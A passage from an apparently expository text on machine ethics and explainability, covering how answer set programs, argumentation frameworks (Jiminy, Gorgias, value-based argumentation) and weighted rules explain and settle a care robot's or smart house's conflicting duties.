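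But a satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember the connection.

MYCIN's strategy was hidden too. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism had a lower number, and the numbers only recorded the order in which people had entered the rules. The order of conditions within a rule sometimes had a purpose that nobody had written down. The alcoholism rule first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child drank. Clancey's team later built NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately from the medical facts, but the team had to spend many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each condition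 was for.

Clancey had originally thought of justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he preferred a "design rationale", which records how people had used the earlier version of a system and where it fell short. For the rule about advance refusals, the rationale might be that before the rule was added, the robot gave patients a drug they had refused in writing. That would help the next designer avoid removing the rule by mistake, but a patient who contests the rule would still need an argument that it is right.

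### Answering "why not give?"

After a consultation, a physician could also ask MYCIN why it had not asked about something. A care robot has to explain omissions too, such as a dose it did not give. Consider again the patient with dementia who refuses a dose that is due, having signed an advance refusal years ago:

```
due.   refuses.   lacks_capacity.   advance_refusal.

r1:   give ← due, not ab(r1).
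r2:   ab(r1) ← refuses, not ab(r2).
r3:   ab(r2) ← lacks_capacity, not ab(r3).
r4:   ab(r3) ← advance_refusal.
```

The only answer set contains the four facts plus `ab(r1)` and `ab(r3)`. It does not contain `give` or any reason for leaving it out. Schulz and Toni point out in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) that an answer set is a plain list, and a doctor who relies on one needs to know why something is or is not on it.

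A system can explain why `give` is in an answer set by citing one rule whose conditions all hold, but explaining why it is missing requires showing that every rule that could have produced it fails. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) does this with s(CASP), which works backwards from a question to the facts. Before running a program, s(CASP) generates a second set of rules, called dual rules, for the negative conclusions.

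For `give`, the construction has three steps. The system collects every rule with `give` as its head, which here is only r1. It then reads "if" as "if and only if", so that `give` holds exactly when `due` holds and `ab(r1)` does not. Finally it negates both sides: `give` fails exactly when `due` fails or `ab(r1)` holds. Doing the same for the other rules yields:

```
not give     ← not due.
not give     ← due, ab(r1).
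not ab(r1)   ← not refuses.
not ab(r1)   ← refuses, ab(r2).
not ab(r2)   ← not lacks_capacity.
not ab(r2)   ← lacks_capacity, ab(r3).
not ab(r3)   ← not advance_refusal.
```

The system can now prove `not give` like any other conclusion. The second line requires `due`, which is a fact, and `ab(r1)`, which follows from r2 if `refuses` holds and `ab(r2)` fails. Continuing down to the facts produces a proof tree:

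```
not give, because
    due, and
    ab(r1), because
        refuses, and
        not ab(r2), because
            lacks_capacity, and
            ab(r3), because
                advance_refusal
```

The designer can attach an English phrase to each condition. With suitable phrases, the tree becomes: "The robot is withholding the drug. A dose is due, but the patient refuses it. She lacks capacity, but she refused this drug in advance." The engine does not check the phrases against the rules, so a careless designer can produce a fluent explanation of something the program did not do.

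If the designer supplies no phrases, s(CASP) renders a negative condition as "there is no evidence that" the condition holds. Arias and colleagues tested the system on a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating heart failure. The program recommended a drug called an ACE inhibitor partly because there was no evidence that the patient was pregnant. The wording is apt because perhaps nobody asked her, and a doctor who sees the line can check whether she is pregnant.

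A why-not explanation can also help a designer find missing rules. In the double-effect program, the third prohibition depended on a name that no rule defined. A proof tree for the claim that this prohibition does not apply to Alpha would end at `not imp(benefitsCosts, alpha)`. A designer who expected a calculation beneath that line would know to check for a missing rule.

The tree may not contain every reason. Suppose another patient refuses a drug that is not yet due. The first dual rule applies and the second does not, so the explanation is that no dose is due. A nurse who reads it does not learn of the refusal and will be surprised when the next dose is due. s(CASP) adds the extra condition `due` to the second rule to avoid repeated searching and redundant explanations. Arias and colleagues suggest an option that would generate the alternative explanations but take more computing time.

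### Which facts made the difference

The proof tree for the patient with dementia lists four facts, and her daughter might want to contest any of them. But if the daughter persuades the doctors that her mother has capacity, the robot will still withhold the drug, because a capable patient's refusal is also a reason to withhold it. So the diagnosis makes no difference to the outcome, even though it appears in the tree.

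A contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the system chose one option over a named alternative, avoids this problem. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation methods for answer set programming, describes a method from 2023. The method looks for a program that produces the alternative and is as similar as possible to the original. It then reports which rules led to the actual result, which would have led to the alternative, and what had to be removed.

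To ask why the robot withholds the drug instead of giving it, the designer can add `r5: withhold ← not give`. Removing any one of four lines is then enough to make the program conclude `give`:

| Line removed | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| `refuses` | she is not refusing now |
| `advance_refusal` | she did not refuse in advance |
| r2 | a refusal is no reason to withhold the drug |
| r4 | an advance refusal does not restore the refusal of a patient without capacity |

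Removing `due`, `lacks_capacity` or r3 alone would not change the decision. The method lets the user mark some lines as fixed. If the daughter fixes the rules, she gets the two facts worth contesting, and she has grounds to challenge the decision if she knows that her mother withdrew the advance refusal. A designer or an ethics committee can fix the facts instead, to find the two rules worth debating.

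### Explanations read off a proof and explanations rebuilt afterwards

When s(CASP) answers a question, the proof it finds is also the explanation. Most answer set solvers instead replace the variables in the rules with particular names, search for a set of conclusions that passes the test for an answer set, and return only that set. According to Fandinno and Schulz, the only obvious answer to why that set is a solution is that it meets the requirements for one. A separate tool has to rebuild the reasoning afterwards, and Eiter and colleagues classify most current explanation methods as working this way.

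One such tool, xclingo, connects each conclusion in an answer set to the positive conditions of a rule that supports it. It ignores the conditions marked `not`. Another, xASP2, first works out cautiously which statements must be true or false in every answer set, and then finds a smallest set of further statements that it has to assume false. From these and the facts, it rebuilds a derivation. Going by the survey's descriptions, the three tools would explain `withhold` in the dementia case very differently:

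| Tool | Source of the explanation | Explanation of `withhold` |
|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | the proof that answered the question | the full tree, down to `advance_refusal` |
| xclingo | a finished answer set | r5, with nothing beneath it |
| xASP2 | a finished answer set | r5, with `give` beneath it, marked as false |

If the daughter asks xclingo why her mother's refusal counts, she gets `ab(r1)` supported by `refuses`. The explanation omits the dementia and the advance refusal, which she is likely to ask about. A designer using xclingo would have to express such reasons as positive conditions.

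Several of these papers share an example that shows how much the negative conditions can matter. An ophthalmologist's program recommends a lens implant for Peter, a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. If we count only positive conditions, the reason is that he is short-sighted, which is just as good a reason for glasses, contact lenses or laser surgery. The program chose the implant because it had ruled out glasses due to the sports, contact lenses due to his fear, and surgery due to his finances.

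Dyoub and colleagues distinguish models that are interpretable by design from black boxes explained afterwards. They warn that explanations of black boxes often rely on a simpler model that does not match the original. Answer set programs fall between the two, because their rules can be inspected but their explanations usually come afterwards. A derivation rebuilt after solving is safer than an approximation, because it uses the program's own rules and facts and anyone can check that each step follows. It may still differ from the path the solver took. It may also be one of several, since *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) points out that an answer set can have more than one explanation.

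Liao and colleagues worked with an eldercare robot that ranked its actions using a principle learned from cases. The robot could not explain its choices because much of the knowledge behind them was implicit. Liao and colleagues translated that knowledge into assumption-based argumentation and designed the translation so that the justified actions match the ones the robot would choose. The robot does not use those arguments to decide, so the reliability of the explanation depends on how well the justified actions match its choices.

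### When the rules support both answers

The explanations so far concern programs with one answer set. With the rules `give ← not withhold` and `withhold ← not give`, which have two, s(CASP) would justify `give` like this:

```
give, because
    not withhold, because
        give is assumed
```

The justification of `withhold` is the same with the two words swapped. Eiter and colleagues give another example, in which the manager of the Bremen Town Musicians sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and it is a musician unless he sells it. The tool's justification for the sale assumes that the sale happens. This reasoning is valid under the definition of an answer set, but it gives no reason to prefer this answer to the other.

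The circularity is harder to spot in the medication dilemma of Baldi and colleagues. In one extension, the explanation for giving the drug is the patient's high risk. In the other, the explanation for withholding it is her refusal. Each explanation sounds complete, so a patient who sees only one could easily believe that the rules required that decision, when either a person chose between the two or the robot took whichever answer its solver found first. A trace of the rules doesn't contain that choice, so an accurate record has to include it separately.

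A method called why-not provenance describes the program as a whole instead of one answer set, by listing the changes that would settle whether a conclusion holds. For `give`, Fandinno and Schulz's worked example implies two possibilities: adding `give` as a fact, or deleting the rule for `withhold` while keeping the rule for `give` and not adding `withhold` as a fact. Since both are changes, the reader learns that the current program leaves `give` undecided, because both rules are present and neither conclusion is a fact.

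Other tools let users explore the answer sets. One of them, fasp, identifies statements that are true in some answer sets but not all, such as `give` in the dilemma, and lets the user require or forbid each one to see what follows. But none of the methods that Eiter and colleagues survey can give a single explanation of why a conclusion appears in a particular group of answer sets, so the user has to ask about each set separately.

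Explaining why one answer set is better than another is just as hard. Designers often express preferences as weak constraints, which add a penalty when a solution breaks them, and the solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total penalty. No method in the survey directly explains why the chosen answer set is the best one. A user can require a penalty lower than that minimum and ask why no answer set meets the requirement, but the resulting explanation describes a failed search, which a patient may not find helpful.

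### Explanations too long to read

The proof tree for the dementia patient has seven lines below the top one. A tree from a realistic knowledge base can have hundreds, and the same conclusion may have many trees. Fandinno and Schulz describe a program in which a conclusion takes n steps and either of two facts is enough at each step. The conclusion has 2ⁿ smallest explanations, so ten steps give 1,024. Any method that lists the smallest sets of facts behind a conclusion has this problem.

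Designers can shorten explanations in several ways, each of which hides something:

- They can treat some negative conditions as defaults that need no explanation. In an example about a light that stays on, this leaves one explanation where other methods produce a number that doubles with each moment in which nothing happens. Applied to Peter's lenses, it would remove the reasons that matter.
- They can leave out intermediate steps. Schulz and Toni's method records which argument attacks which, so a long derivation does not make its explanation longer, though many conflicts do.
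- They can limit the explanation to the question. In the heart-failure program, 1,024 answer sets contain the ACE inhibitor, because treatments that have nothing to do with it can vary freely. In the 2020 comparison by Arias and colleagues, xclingo took almost two minutes to explain the selected and discarded treatments in all of them. s(CASP) builds only the part of an answer set that bears on the question, and it took 0.35 seconds.

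s(CASP) also offers short, medium and long versions of the same tree, and the reader can expand branches on a web page. A nurse could start with "she refused it in advance", while a designer opens every line. MYCIN had no way to make this distinction. According to Wallis and Shortliffe, it adapted its replies to the topic under discussion, but not to the aims or the characteristics of the person asking.

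Eiter and colleagues consider explaining large programs concisely an open problem. They report early work in which a language model translates a user's question into a formal one, then translates the resulting set of conflicting rules into ordinary language. This could save patients from having to read formal notation, but the rules do not control the translation. A cautious designer would keep the formal explanation alongside the translated one so that someone can compare them.

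### One readable rule and a whole program

Dyoub and colleagues state that logic rules are "easily comprehensible by humans", but they use "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" interchangeably, so it is hard to tell whether they mean that people can read a rule, predict what the program will do, or follow an explanation of a decision.

In a 2018 experiment, participants could not learn a concept from the data by themselves but could correctly apply a definition that a program had learned. This is good evidence that people can use a definition written as logical rules, but it does not show that they could predict the behaviour of a program with hundreds of interacting rules.

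A rule is easier to understand in isolation if it can't have exceptions. Someone who reads `give ← due` knows that the program concludes `give` whenever a dose is due, whatever else the file contains. The default `give ← due, not ab(r1)` lets a designer add exceptions without changing the rule, but a reader can't tell when it applies without checking the rest of the file. They have to find every rule that could produce `ab(r1)`, and every rule that could block those rules.

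Even a rule without exceptions is unclear if its words are unclear. Clancey found that the meaning of "significance" in MYCIN had broadened to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program still performed well, but the rules that used the word had become harder to understand and change. The shortcut `refuses ← allergic` would cause the same problem by broadening "refuses" to include being allergic.

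Some rules are hard to read on their own. One of MYCIN's rules listed five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid, each with weights for and against several types of meningitis. An expert summarized it as viral meningitis below 40, and bacterial, fungal or tuberculous meningitis above 100. Clancey doubted that a physician new to MYCIN could safely change the rule without an explanation of why it was correct.

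The opposite is more common in small ethical programs, where each line is easy to read but the lines' combined effect is hard to understand. McCarthy's boat limit and his sentence about Jesus were each clear, but he did not notice that together they made the crossing harder.

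## Settling conflicts between duties by argument

When a high-risk patient refuses her medicine, the six rules of the medication dilemma yield two extensions, and Baldi and colleagues leave the choice between them to a person. Because a machine may face a conflict when nobody is available to decide, some systems make the choice themselves by ranking either the values behind the arguments or the people who put them forward.

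### Five arguments about calling the police

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, work through the case of the smart house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Possession is illegal where the family lives. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law have each given it norms, most of them labelled with the values they serve, and from these and its observations the house builds five arguments:

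| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, the house should not alert the police | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | law | A minor who smokes marijuana acts illegally, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour | health, legality |
| C | manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it | good of consumers, privacy |
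| D | child | If the marijuana is medical, it does not follow that smoking it is illegal | none |
| E | background knowledge | An observation shows that the smoking is recreational | none |

The attacks between them are:

```
A ⇄ B ⇄ C
    ↑
    D ← E
```

A and C contradict B's conclusion. D keeps the claim that the child is smoking and contradicts only the step from smoking to illegality. E contradicts D's assumption that the marijuana is medical.

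Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred extension and D belongs to none. That leaves B in conflict with A and C, with attacks in both directions. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, in which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, in which it does not.

Some elaborations settle the conflict without any ranking. Suppose the house has no evidence of recreational use, which removes E. Nothing then attacks D, D defeats B, and the only preferred extension is {A, C, D}, so the house does not involve the police.

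Telling the parents is a step inside A, and none of the other arguments opposes that step. But A is a single node in the graph, so a house that rejects A also loses its reason for telling them. A designer could avoid this by making the step a separate argument.

### Ranking the values

To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues rank the values in the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good of consumers, health. The extension {B, E} serves legality and health, and {A, C, E} serves the other four values and health. Comparing two sets of values takes a further rule, known as a lifting principle, and they consider two:

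```
democratic:   V₁ ⪰ V₂   if for every v in V₂ there is a v′ in V₁ with v′ ≥ v
elitist:      V₁ ⪰ V₂   if there is a v in V₂ such that v′ ≥ v for every v′ in V₁
```

Under the democratic principle, {B, E} wins because legality outranks every value on the other side. The house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, the extensions tie because both contain health, the lowest value in the ranking.

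The principles' names are misleading when the ranking is complete, because the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set and the elitist principle only the lowest. Privacy, autonomy and the good of consumers therefore make no difference to the result under either principle. If someone swaps the top two values, responsibility and legality, the democratic principle selects {A, C, E} and the house does not call the police.

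### An explanation made of attacks and defences

If the family asks why the house called the police, it can first derive B from the observation and the two legal norms. It can then defend B by naming each attacker and answering it:

```
B: alert the police
├─ attacker A (the parents will deal with it)       answer: B attacks A
├─ attacker C (customers deserve privacy)           answer: B attacks C
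└─ attacker D (it may be medical)                   answer: E attacks D
```

Researchers treat such an explanation as a game in which one player puts forward attacking arguments and the other must answer every one. This suits people with a particular objection, who can go straight to it. For example, the teenager who raises medical use learns that the house observed recreational use, and can dispute that observation.

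The parents get a worse answer because it is circular. The house rejects A because it accepts B, and it can accept B only if it rejects A. The parents could defend A in the same game and win just as easily. The house decided against them because of the ranking of values, so an honest explanation has to include that ranking. Liao and colleagues include it by stating which extension the house selected and under which lifting principle. They also suggest showing the extensions the house did not select.

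### Three ways out of a dilemma

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, the 2023 successor to that paper, Liao and colleagues avoid a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders because the parties may not agree on one. Jiminy starts with a separate set of norms for each stakeholder. If the stakeholders' recommendations conflict, it tries up to three remedies in turn.

Their example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders have these norms:

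- The law requires the device to comply with the law, and requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user wants the device to protect its users' privacy, and also to report grave dangers to the authorities.
- The manufacturer wants the device to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. It also supplies the norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there.

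**Adding attacks.** Jiminy first puts all the parties' arguments into one graph, which shows the attacks between parties. The speaker example then has two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger. In the other, it protects privacy. Neither contains the duty to comply with the law, because the argument for collecting data defeats that duty and the duty does not attack back. This formally resolves two of the original conflicts, but only by excluding the legal duty.

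**Adding arguments.** Next, Jiminy merges the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several parties. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together yield an argument for complying with the GDPR, which neither party could have built alone. This argument attacks the one for collecting data and so reinstates the duty to comply with the law. The speaker now has three extensions to choose from instead of two. In a variant of the example, however, the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The merged norms produce a permission that defeats both the privacy argument and the argument for collecting data, which leaves only one extension.

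**Revising attacks.** If the dilemma remains, Jiminy applies norms of its own, which rank the stakeholders according to the situation:

```
collects_data  ⇒  law > manufacturer
threat         ⇒  law > user
no threat      ⇒  user > law
```

The speaker collects data and has detected a threat, so the law outranks the other two parties. Lower-ranked arguments can no longer successfully attack the law's arguments, and one extension remains. The speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger.

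The speaker reports the danger because the duty to comply with the law defeats the only argument against reporting, the user's own privacy argument. That duty stands because the ranking cancels the attacks on it, so the explanation is not circular. If a user wants to know why the law outranks her when there is a threat, the explanation gives only the line `threat ⇒ law > user`, with no reason for it.

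### What counts as an addition, and who may make it

Liao and colleagues prove that the first two remedies keep every argument and attack from the previous stage, so both are additive changes to the graph. The third removes some attacks and reverses others. But McCarthy defines an additive elaboration in terms of sentences. The person who writes `threat ⇒ law > user` adds a sentence and leaves the parties' norms unchanged, and the engine edits the graph. By his definition, all three remedies are additive for the people who write the norms.

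Changing the ranking later is harder. Suppose the designer decides that the user should outrank the law whenever the speaker overhears a conversation with a doctor. If the speaker overhears one during a threat, the new rule and the old rule support opposite rankings and attack each other, which creates a dilemma about who decides. For the new rule to prevail, the designer has to edit the old rule's condition.

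Stakeholders also cannot use their views of what ought to be done to attack the ranking in Jiminy's norms, although the user's norms can attack the manufacturer's. They can only dispute the facts on which the ranking depends, for instance by arguing that a situation is not life-threatening. Liao and colleagues describe the source of the ranking as specific to each domain and assume that someone has supplied it. Whoever supplies the ranking can decide every dilemma that the first two remedies leave unresolved.

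During a threat, the law outranks the user on every question, even those unrelated to the threat. The definition also produces some rankings that nobody specified, because it compares only the stakeholders that two arguments do not share. An argument built from the law's and the manufacturer's norms therefore outranks one built from the manufacturer's alone, even if Jiminy's norms put the manufacturer above the law.

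The parties can limit this power by agreeing to accept the first remedy that resolves a dilemma, so that Jiminy ranks them only when necessary, as it is in the speaker example.

### Values that block attacks

The idea of ranking arguments by their values goes back to Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. He imagines two people debating income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects that enterprise should be rewarded. Each can see the force of the other's argument without giving up their own, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

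Bench-Capon therefore separates attack from defeat. Each argument has one value, and an audience is a ranking of the values:

```
X defeats Y   if   X attacks Y, and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's
```

In the earlier care robot example, the argument for giving the medication and the argument for respecting the patient's refusal attack each other. If the first is based on health and the second on autonomy, an audience that puts health first keeps only the first argument's attack on the second, and the robot gives the drug. An audience that puts autonomy first gets the opposite result. This method removes attacks before finding extensions, whereas the 2019 version of the smart house finds the extensions first and then compares them.

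Bench-Capon shows that ranking the values leaves exactly one preferred extension, as long as no closed loop of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value. This condition can fail in a care home. If two patients need the robot at the same moment, the arguments for helping each of them are both based on health, so no ranking of values can decide between them.

Some arguments succeed whatever the ranking. Take a ring of three arguments, with h₁ and h₂ appealing to health and a to autonomy:

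```
h₁ → h₂ → a → h₁
```

If autonomy comes first, h₂'s attack on a fails, so a is accepted and defeats h₁, which leaves h₂ undefeated. The extension is {a, h₂}. If health comes first, a's attack on h₁ fails, so h₁ is accepted and defeats h₂, a's only attacker. The extension is {a, h₁}. The argument a is in both extensions. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable, and calls arguments like h₁ and h₂, whose acceptance depends on the ranking, subjectively acceptable. A system can explain why it accepts a without mentioning a ranking, and people who disagree about health and autonomy have no reason to disagree about a.

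A later paper, *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019), argues that programs of this kind can take into account considerations that their designers never modelled. It uses the fable of the ant, who worked all summer and has food, and the grasshopper, who played and has none. If the grasshopper has a gun, an ant that plans with a fixed diagram of possible events, none of which involves a gun, will refuse to share its food and get shot. An ant that weighs arguments can add the grasshopper's argument, that the ant will be shot if it refuses, without changing the diagram. But the grasshopper may be bluffing, so the ant also has to decide whether to believe the threat.

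Bench-Capon thinks programs that settle conflicts by argument also give better excuses when things go wrong. Saying "I obeyed my rules" or "I maximised my expected utility" explains an action without excusing it. A program that cites its preferences, which still come from its designer, lets people judge those preferences. People may find, for example, that the program put its own minor interests above someone else's serious needs.

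### Priorities among rules in Gorgias

The Gorgias system, which its developers introduced in 1994, attaches priorities to individual rules instead of ranking values or stakeholders. Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi (2022), in *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, illustrate it with someone who needs a bag but is short of money. Here are the same five rules adapted to the care robot:

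```
r1:   give if a dose is due
r2:   withhold, assuming the dose is not urgent
p1:   prefer r2 to r1 if the patient refuses
p2:   prefer r1 to r2
c1:   prefer p1 to p2
```

Suppose a patient refuses a dose that is due. Without c1, priorities p1 and p2 balance each other, so Gorgias can defend either giving or withholding the dose. Adding c1 breaks the tie in favour of withholding it and requires no change to existing lines. Gorgias can then defend giving the dose only by assuming that it is urgent.

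An explanation from Gorgias has up to three parts, each drawn from a different kind of rule:

| Part | Where it comes from | What a nurse might read |
|---|---|---|
| attributive: the basic reason for the decision | r2 | The robot is withholding the drug because the dose is not urgent. |
| contrastive: why this reason beats the alternative | p1 and c1 | This is stronger than the reason for giving it, that a dose is due, because the patient refuses. |
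| actionable: what someone should check | the assumption in r2 | "Not urgent" is an assumption and needs confirming. |

The actionable part is especially useful here because it shows the nurse the one fact that could still change the decision. With negation as failure, the system would have treated the dose as not urgent without showing that information was missing.

Gorgias also requires less foresight from the designer than abnormality predicates do. Rule r1 above has no condition for exceptions, but a designer who knows its name can still override it later by adding an opposing rule and a priority.

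Larger policies are hard to read in this form. Spanoudakis and colleagues encode a policy for sorting social media posts that takes five sentences in English. Under this policy, for example, posts from the user's manager are important, but the manager's political posts should disappear if they are negative. The program has 19 rules, and 16 of them set priorities between rules. Someone reading one of these 16 learns little about which posts the user will see.

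Their applications suggest that the explanations can still work well for people who never see the rules. Medica, which decides how much of a patient's medical record someone may see, cites the article of law behind each decision. A person who wants fuller access can ask what further information would justify it. GAID, an assistant for gynaecologists that covers 137 diseases, lists the suspected diseases, the reasons for each, and what the doctor could investigate next.

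### Does the decision carry its explanation with it?

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue for this approach on the ground that a system that decides by weighing arguments produces explanations as a "byproduct". Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and sometimes has to recharge. Requests do not tell the robot how urgent a task is, since patients could exaggerate to get served first. The robot therefore has to work with the probabilities of different situations, such as a patient wanting water or needing resuscitation. For each possible situation, and each moral principle that applies to it, the robot builds an argument for the actions that the principle permits. It then adds up the support for each action, including how well the action serves the robot's ordinary goals, and chooses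 the action with the highest total.

Their reasoning comes to this:

1. To decide is to weigh reasons for and against the options.
2. Arguments encode reasons.
3. The explanations people want from such a system give its reasons for acting.
4. People can understand those reasons if the system deliberates in familiar human concepts.
5. The graph of arguments behind a decision therefore contains an explanation that people can understand.

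Premise 1 holds for this robot by design, except when it chooses between two actions with the same total. It makes that choice at random, and the graph contains no reason for it. Baum and colleagues also consider a robot whose decision-making is a black box, perhaps because it learned how to pursue its goals. They acknowledge that arguments reconstructed after its decisions might not give its true reasons.

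Premise 2 leaves out how strong the reasons are and how they combine. Suppose one action scores 18 for moral reasons and 3 for ordinary goals, while another scores 10 for each. Adding the scores favours the first action by 21 to 20, but multiplying them favours the second by 100 to 54. Baum and colleagues add the scores, though they have not settled on this as the right method. The graph would show a patient the total but would not explain why the scores should be added.

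Premise 3 is partly right about a patient who wants to contest a decision. She may also want to know why a principle holds, but the robot takes its principles as already chosen and justified. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, these principles are stored without the reasoning behind them.

The problem with premise 4 is the number of arguments. If three waiting requests could each turn out to be any of ten tasks, there are 1,000 possible situations. If two principles apply in each, the robot builds 2,000 arguments for a single decision. A nurse could understand any one of them but could not read them all. Someone has to select the ones that matter, and Baum and colleagues leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph.

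Unlike many other methods, deciding by argument automatically produces a faithful record of the reasoning. But turning that record into an explanation takes further work, as the three-part explanations in Gorgias show.

The approach also makes it impossible to prove in advance that the robot will always attempt a rescue, because several likely but minor reasons can together outweigh one that is unlikely but grave. Baum and colleagues accept this uncertainty for many uses, but they would want firm rules for autonomous weapons and trading systems.

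### Guidelines or strict norms

Kakas, one of the designers of Gorgias, defends this flexibility as a virtue. In his 2025 tutorial, *AI Ethics & Philosophy of Logic*, he argues that designers should give machines moral guidelines, which hold for the most part, instead of relying only on strict norms. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought moral reasoning could not be as rigorous as science. On this view, a wise person weighs general principles against the particulars of the case and is lenient where an absolute rule would go wrong.

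Kakas adds that societies have never managed to make people behave well by rules alone, and he expects no clever solution for machines either. People therefore need to be able to hold a machine to account and correct it. An explanation should show which values a decision upholds and which it violates, so that the people affected can contest it. He also thinks that machines should develop morally through experience and coaching, as people do. He considers strict logic unsuited to both purposes, because what anyone learns from experience is open to revision.

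The case for settling conflicts by argument is persuasive for duties like keeping the curtains open or bringing medicine on time, where new exceptions keep turning up. It is weaker for prohibitions that exist because people do not trust anyone's judgement in the moment. A ban on filming patients in the bathroom protects them much less if the robot can argue for an exception. Kakas proposes that regulators test systems before release, as they test medicines, which might catch a robot that is too good at justifying exceptions.

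Kakas holds that argumentation covers the whole range from strict norms to guidelines, so a designer can also mix the two. In assumption-based argumentation, for example, a ban that rests on no assumptions is strict, while other duties can remain guidelines. Someone still has to decide which duties are strict, and if two strict rules conflict, the robot has no way to resolve the conflict.

### Where the disagreement goes

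All these systems are open to the objection that they move a moral conflict elsewhere instead of resolving it. The smart house can choose between the parents and the police because someone ranked legality above responsibility. Liao and colleagues take that ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply rankings eventually, and suggest that users might set their own in systems that can do little harm. They also say that another layer of argument might decide the ranking. Gorgias already allows such layers, but in the medication example the top one, c1, has no reason supporting it.

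Moving a conflict from the verdict to the ranking of values can still be worthwhile. A family that disagrees with the house's decision can point to how two values are ranked and ask who chose that order, which is easier than disputing a verdict with no visible source. Some disagreements also turn out not to depend on the ranking. The question of medical use was about a fact, and an objectively acceptable argument holds under any ranking.

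The remaining disagreements are between people who rank values differently, and combining their rankings is a problem in its own right. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, imagine three experts advising on a ban on diesel cars:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy | infrastructure | fairness | environment |
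| Expert 2 | economy | environment | fairness | infrastructure |
| Expert 3 | fairness | environment | economy | infrastructure |

The Borda rule is one way to combine the experts' rankings. It gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. The resulting ranking doesn't match that of any expert on the panel, and someone had to choose the Borda rule to produce it.

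The experts could instead vote on the attacks and keep those that most of them think succeed. Lisowski and colleagues prove that when the voting method meets several natural requirements, there may be no ranking of values that justifies the result. They also prove that different rankings can justify the same attacks, and that under standard requirements the collective outcome can depend on which of these rankings one attributes to each person.

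Voting on attacks can fail to settle a dispute, such as one about a camera in a patient's bedroom. The argument from health supports leaving it on all night, the argument from autonomy supports letting her switch it on or off each evening, and the argument from privacy supports removing it. Each attacks the other two. A nurse ranks health first, then autonomy, then privacy. The patient's daughter ranks autonomy first, then privacy, then health, and her doctor ranks privacy first, then health, then autonomy. By two votes to one, health defeats autonomy, autonomy defeats privacy, and privacy defeats health. The three arguments form a cycle in which none can defend itself, so the only preferred extension is empty. The robot that combines the three rankings therefore has no answer, even though each person had a clear one.

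## Weighing duties with numbers

A system that uses only a ranking of health before autonomy can't tell how much more health matters in a given case, so it treats a missed vitamin pill like a missed heart drug. Numbers can record the difference. They should also make the system easy to extend, because a new consideration needs only a score. But a patient who learns that her refusal scored 9 still doesn't know why it scored 9, or why 9 was enough.

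### The medication dilemma with weights

Baldi and colleagues add weights to their six rules for the medication dilemma. They weight only facts about the situation, because they don't want to fix in advance how much each ethical principle counts. In their example the risk of physical harm scores 7 out of 10 and the patient's refusal scores 9:

```
refuses ←                                 weight 9
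risk ←                                    weight 7
give ← risk, act_beneficently
withhold ← refuses, respect_autonomy
ca ← give, refuses
cb ← withhold, risk
```

As before, `ca` is the contrary of respecting autonomy and `cb` the contrary of acting beneficently. An attack weighs as much as the weakest fact in its derivation. Assumptions have infinite weight, so they are never the weakest part.

```
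attack on respect_autonomy   uses risk and refuses:   min(7, 9) = 7
attack on act_beneficently   uses refuses and risk:   min(9, 7) = 7
```

The user then sets an inconsistency budget, which is the heaviest attack the program may disregard. With a budget below 7, the program has the same two stable extensions as the unweighted version. With a budget of 7, it may disregard both attacks, so the set containing both principles becomes a third stable extension.

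The budget applies to the heaviest disregarded attack and not to the total, so disregarding two attacks of weight 7 requires a budget of 7 instead of 14. In a larger knowledge base, a budget of 7 would allow any number of attacks of that weight to be disregarded. The general definition also allows other calculations, and *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2026) describes many ways to compute the strength of arguments, each with different formal properties.

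The third extension yields both `give` and `withhold`, and the robot can't do both, so the extension is not a plan. It shows how much conflict someone would have to overlook to keep both principles. The advice comes from the weights of the actions, which are 7 for `give` and 9 for `withhold`. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the system slightly recommends withholding the drug, though a human operator may overrule it.

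If the refusal scores 6 instead of 9, the advice flips:

| Risk | Refusal | Each attack | `give` | `withhold` | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | withhold |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | give |

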